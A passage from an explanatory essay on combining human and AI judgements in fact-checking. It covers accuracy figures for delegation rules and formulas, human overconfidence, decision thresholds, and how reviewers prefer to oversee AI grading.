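| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |
| A formula that combines people's and the AI's probabilities | 75.3% |

Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked nearly as well as the formula. Collecting a human probability for every statement would have added only about 0.4 points, and it would have raised the average time people spent per statement from about 20 seconds to 45, counting automated statements as zero.

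The formula is more useful where a person must judge every case. The people whose answers it used had been right 73.3% of the time, and it raised their accuracy by two percentage points, removing about 8% of their errors. This supports part of the proposal, since a fixed rule used people's probabilities better than a simple 50% cut-off did.

But the people in that calculation had already seen the AI's probability, so the result doesn't show how much independent judgements could improve a formula. Agarwal and colleagues did not test a system that collects people's answers first, and they point out that people might exaggerate to sway it, much as a forecaster can gain by misreporting when the forecast decides what happens.

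Participants gave the AI's evidence about the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. In the chest X-ray experiment, also by Agarwal and Moehring, radiologists by contrast gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. In fact-checking, 16% of the statements that people called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true.

A rule with a low threshold would not work with that level of overconfidence. Suppose publishing a false statement is 19 times as bad as holding back a true one, which again gives a threshold of 5%. Statements that participants rated as 0% likely to be false would pass, although about one in six was false. A record of outcomes would reveal the problem, but if the organisation corrected every "0%" to "16%", nothing would pass. It would need some other way to tell which of those statements were safe to publish.

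The accuracy figures also treat both kinds of error as equally bad. With a 5% threshold, the AI could approve a statement alone only if its confidence was at least 95%, so people would have to review far more cases. Some reviewers may prefer to focus on the doubtful cases. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers. Many began by checking every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look where they expected the AI to be weak, but they would have to predict its weaknesses correctly, which the students watching the spaceship could barely do.
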